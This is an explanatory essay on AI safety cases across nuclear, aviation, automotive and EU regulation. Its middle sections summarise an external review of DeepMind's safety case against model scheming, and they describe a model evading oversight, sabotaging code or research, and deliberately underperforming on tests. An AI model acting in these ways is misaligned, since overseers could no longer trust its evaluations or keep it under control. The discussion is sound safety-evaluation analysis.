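In Britain, a nuclear site licence obliges the operator to produce a safety case, review it periodically and control any modifications. These duties apply to an AI adviser as they do to a new pump. AI-specific guidance is mostly advisory. For example, Policy@Manchester (2022) describes principles that university researchers and Britain's nuclear regulator wrote together for autonomous systems in hazardous environments. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice on AI.

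Aviation authorities certify aircraft before they enter service. In November 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI. Rules for AI can still miss a system that nobody regards as AI. The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* discusses the Boeing 737 Max, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when it wrongly detected an imminent stall. Boeing may never have thought of MCAS as autonomous, but the software acted without involving the pilots, who did not know it existed at the time of the first crash. A regulator assessing a system's role therefore needs to know what the system can do, regardless of what its makers call it.

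In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can demand a recall if it finds a defect. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report safety problems that occur on the road. The industry has its own guidance for AI, ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers who follow this guidance begin with a safety argument and a set of safety requirements for the AI before they prepare the data and build the model.

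The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. Their developers have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the systems are accurate enough. Developers of AI for electricity supply may assess their own systems, whereas many medical devices need approval from an outside body. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own laws. The Act requires extensive documentation, but not an overall argument that uses the documents to show the system is safe.

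Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, according to the references in *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping systems compliant as they change.

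### Keeping the case valid

The invented safety case covers only version 3.1 of the adviser. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a language model that another company maintains and can change without notice. After such a change, the plant's evidence would describe a model that no longer runs there. The owner can prevent this by keeping a fixed copy of the model or getting the supplier to agree not to change it without permission. But a fixed model will eventually become outdated, for example when the plant rewrites its emergency procedures.

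A model that keeps learning in use causes the same problem gradually. ISO/IEC warn that its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested, so the test evidence becomes weaker even if the model is improving.

Regulators have begun to approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a plan that describes future changes and how each will be tested. A change that stays within the approved plan doesn't need a new application. The AI Act contains a similar provision. Advance approval works for predictable changes, such as retraining a model on more scans from the same type of machine. It is less suitable for a new language model with abilities that nobody has described yet.

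The safety case should also state what experience would disprove it. Suppose the plants that use the adviser record three wrong answers in their first 40 emergencies. If the true error rate were one in 100, three or more errors would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The plants should then withdraw the adviser or restrict its use until somebody finds the cause. This check works only if crews report wrong advice even when it did no harm, and they are less likely to do so if managers blame them for the wrong advice.

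A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how an incident can defeat a safety argument. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the crash for a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a safe state, but the software could not tell that somebody was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their collision detection.

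Cruise's first reports to the US road regulator did not mention that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Without that detail, the regulator could have concluded that the car had stopped as it should. In 2024 the company agreed to a consent order that included a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on auditing AI in physical systems, cites the order and the recall report.

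Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of validated safety cases, which auditors could use to compare systems and trace changes. If 20 plants used the same adviser, an error at one could prompt a review of all 20 cases. Competing companies would have to agree to share information that may embarrass them.

### How frontier developers' safety cases compare

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York, argue that developers use the name but little of the method. Most published proposals focus on the decision to release a finished model, whereas in other industries the case begins before the design and continues until the system goes out of use. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and completing its test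 flights without a crash is only part of the evidence.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published template because it goes straight from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. To fix this, they recommend a hazard log, a running record of each danger, what the developers have done about it, and who is responsible. Someone then has to explicitly accept the remaining risk. British practice requires this risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere may not work for models this unpredictable.

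*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, examines one safety case in detail. The case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model used inside the company could do severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do both, and therefore that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried.

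Barrett and colleagues found no structured hazard log and no numerical limit on acceptable risk. DeepMind had described three ways a model might cause harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions, but had not shown that the list was complete. DeepMind also had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold, which included losses of more than $1 billion and more than 100 deaths from one incident.

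They also attacked the argument itself. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to evade oversight. Severe harm can therefore happen without exceptional stealth if somebody has access to the right system and the ordinary checks fail, which refutes DeepMind's premise as a general rule. The incident is weaker evidence about DeepMind, whose checks may be better than CrowdStrike's.

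Another objection is that DeepMind tested only the model, while employees use it together with tools, stored memory and access to company systems. These can give a model information or abilities that it lacks on its own. The reviewers' diagram of such a system has 11 components, and the tests covered one of them. A model may also fail a test because it deliberately underperforms. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the dangerous abilities in actual use.

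DeepMind explained its main claim to the reviewers before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The best defence of the case is that it may have been a research exercise. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, but judged it by the standard for such a decision. DeepMind had also written in an earlier paper that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society has decided, the company has to say which harms its case covers. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, which made a detailed review possible.

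### Does a safety case only confirm what its authors believe?

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into use, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is an example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

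The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related criticism of safety cases for AI. He argues that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly, which engineers call "paper safety". In their view, a good case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout the project. The reply is fair as a description of the ideal, but the Nimrod case fell short of that ideal even though it came from an industry with long experience of safety engineering.

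A more practical answer is to give somebody the job of proving that the system is unsafe, as Leveson recommends. Barrett and colleagues tried this with DeepMind's safety case. Each reviewer wrote down doubts alone before discussing them, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They also built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the company sign its safety case as an organisation, because named employees may take criticism personally.

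The six reviewers' experience supports outside review more than it supports any particular method. Many of the main problems were evident on a first reading of the case, and the more experienced reviewers found them more easily. Formally weighing the evidence made two of them think harder, but the results were not directly useful. The review took each person about a day a week for three months. DeepMind expected its case to cover successor models for only four months, so a review that long would finish just before the case expired.

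### Who benefits from finding the faults?

Early calls for regulation came when few dangerous expert systems were in use. In 1989 a working party chaired by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden published *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* for Britain's Council for Science and Society. Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, summarises its warnings that the facts or rules in a program may be wrong, that users may understand a term differently, that an unexpected input may confuse the program, and that its advice may rest on values that the people affected do not share. The greatest danger came from programs that controlled equipment such as missiles or power stations without a person in between.

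The Boden report made 13 recommendations, including industry standards and codes of practice. According to *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (Tebbutt, 1988), it also called for a law to ensure that nobody was misled about what a publicly available expert system was. Reviewers disagreed about whether this was too little or too much. Richard Thomas, writing in *Book reviews* (1990), wished the working party had been able to rule out safety-critical uses. J. E. Nicholls of Oxford University feared that developers would ignore the warnings in the rush to install new systems. J. A. G. Hawkins, who worked in industry, complained that the report overlooked the cost of not adopting the technology.

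John Fox argued in an editorial, *Safe expert systems* (1990), that people must be able to find out why a program made an error and, where practical, overrule it. In Muehlhauser's interview *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), Fox said that suppliers had not taken up his team's methods for managing hazards in running programs as widely as he had hoped. He had assumed that suppliers would accept the same duty of care as drug companies, which he later called naive, but they concentrated on winning and keeping customers.

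Fox compared the problem to drug trials, which are expensive and may reveal that a new drug does not work. A supplier that looks hard for faults in its AI pays for the search and may lose the product, while a competitor that doesn't look can keep selling. Fox concluded that AI would probably need regulation like that of the drug industry. He was explaining why others had not adopted his own methods, and some suppliers may have found them too costly for the benefit. But companies have a similar reason not to publish safety cases. DeepMind published its case and received a long list of criticisms, which a company that published nothing would have avoided. Barrett and colleagues worried that their review might discourage others from publishing. Requiring every developer to submit a case for outside review would remove this disadvantage.

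Strict approval can also cost lives if it delays a useful system. Suppose a group of hospitals could start using a dosing AI now or spend a year testing it further. If the AI works as intended, it prevents 45 deaths a year, and if it has a hidden fault, it causes 200. With a fault probability of *p*, starting now saves on average

45 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p*

lives during that year. At a probability of 10 percent, the delay costs about 20 lives. At 30 percent, it saves about 28. The two choices are equal at about 18 percent. Regulators rarely know this probability, and the public is more likely to blame them for a death caused by a system they approved than for one that a delayed system would have prevented.

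The calculation changes if the hospitals can introduce the AI in stages, because some patients then benefit early and a hidden fault harms fewer people. Staged introduction would not help with an emergency adviser at a reactor, because years may pass before the first emergency, and the staff would learn almost nothing about the adviser in the meantime. The reactor's owner has to find the faults on a simulator before the crew relies on the advice.
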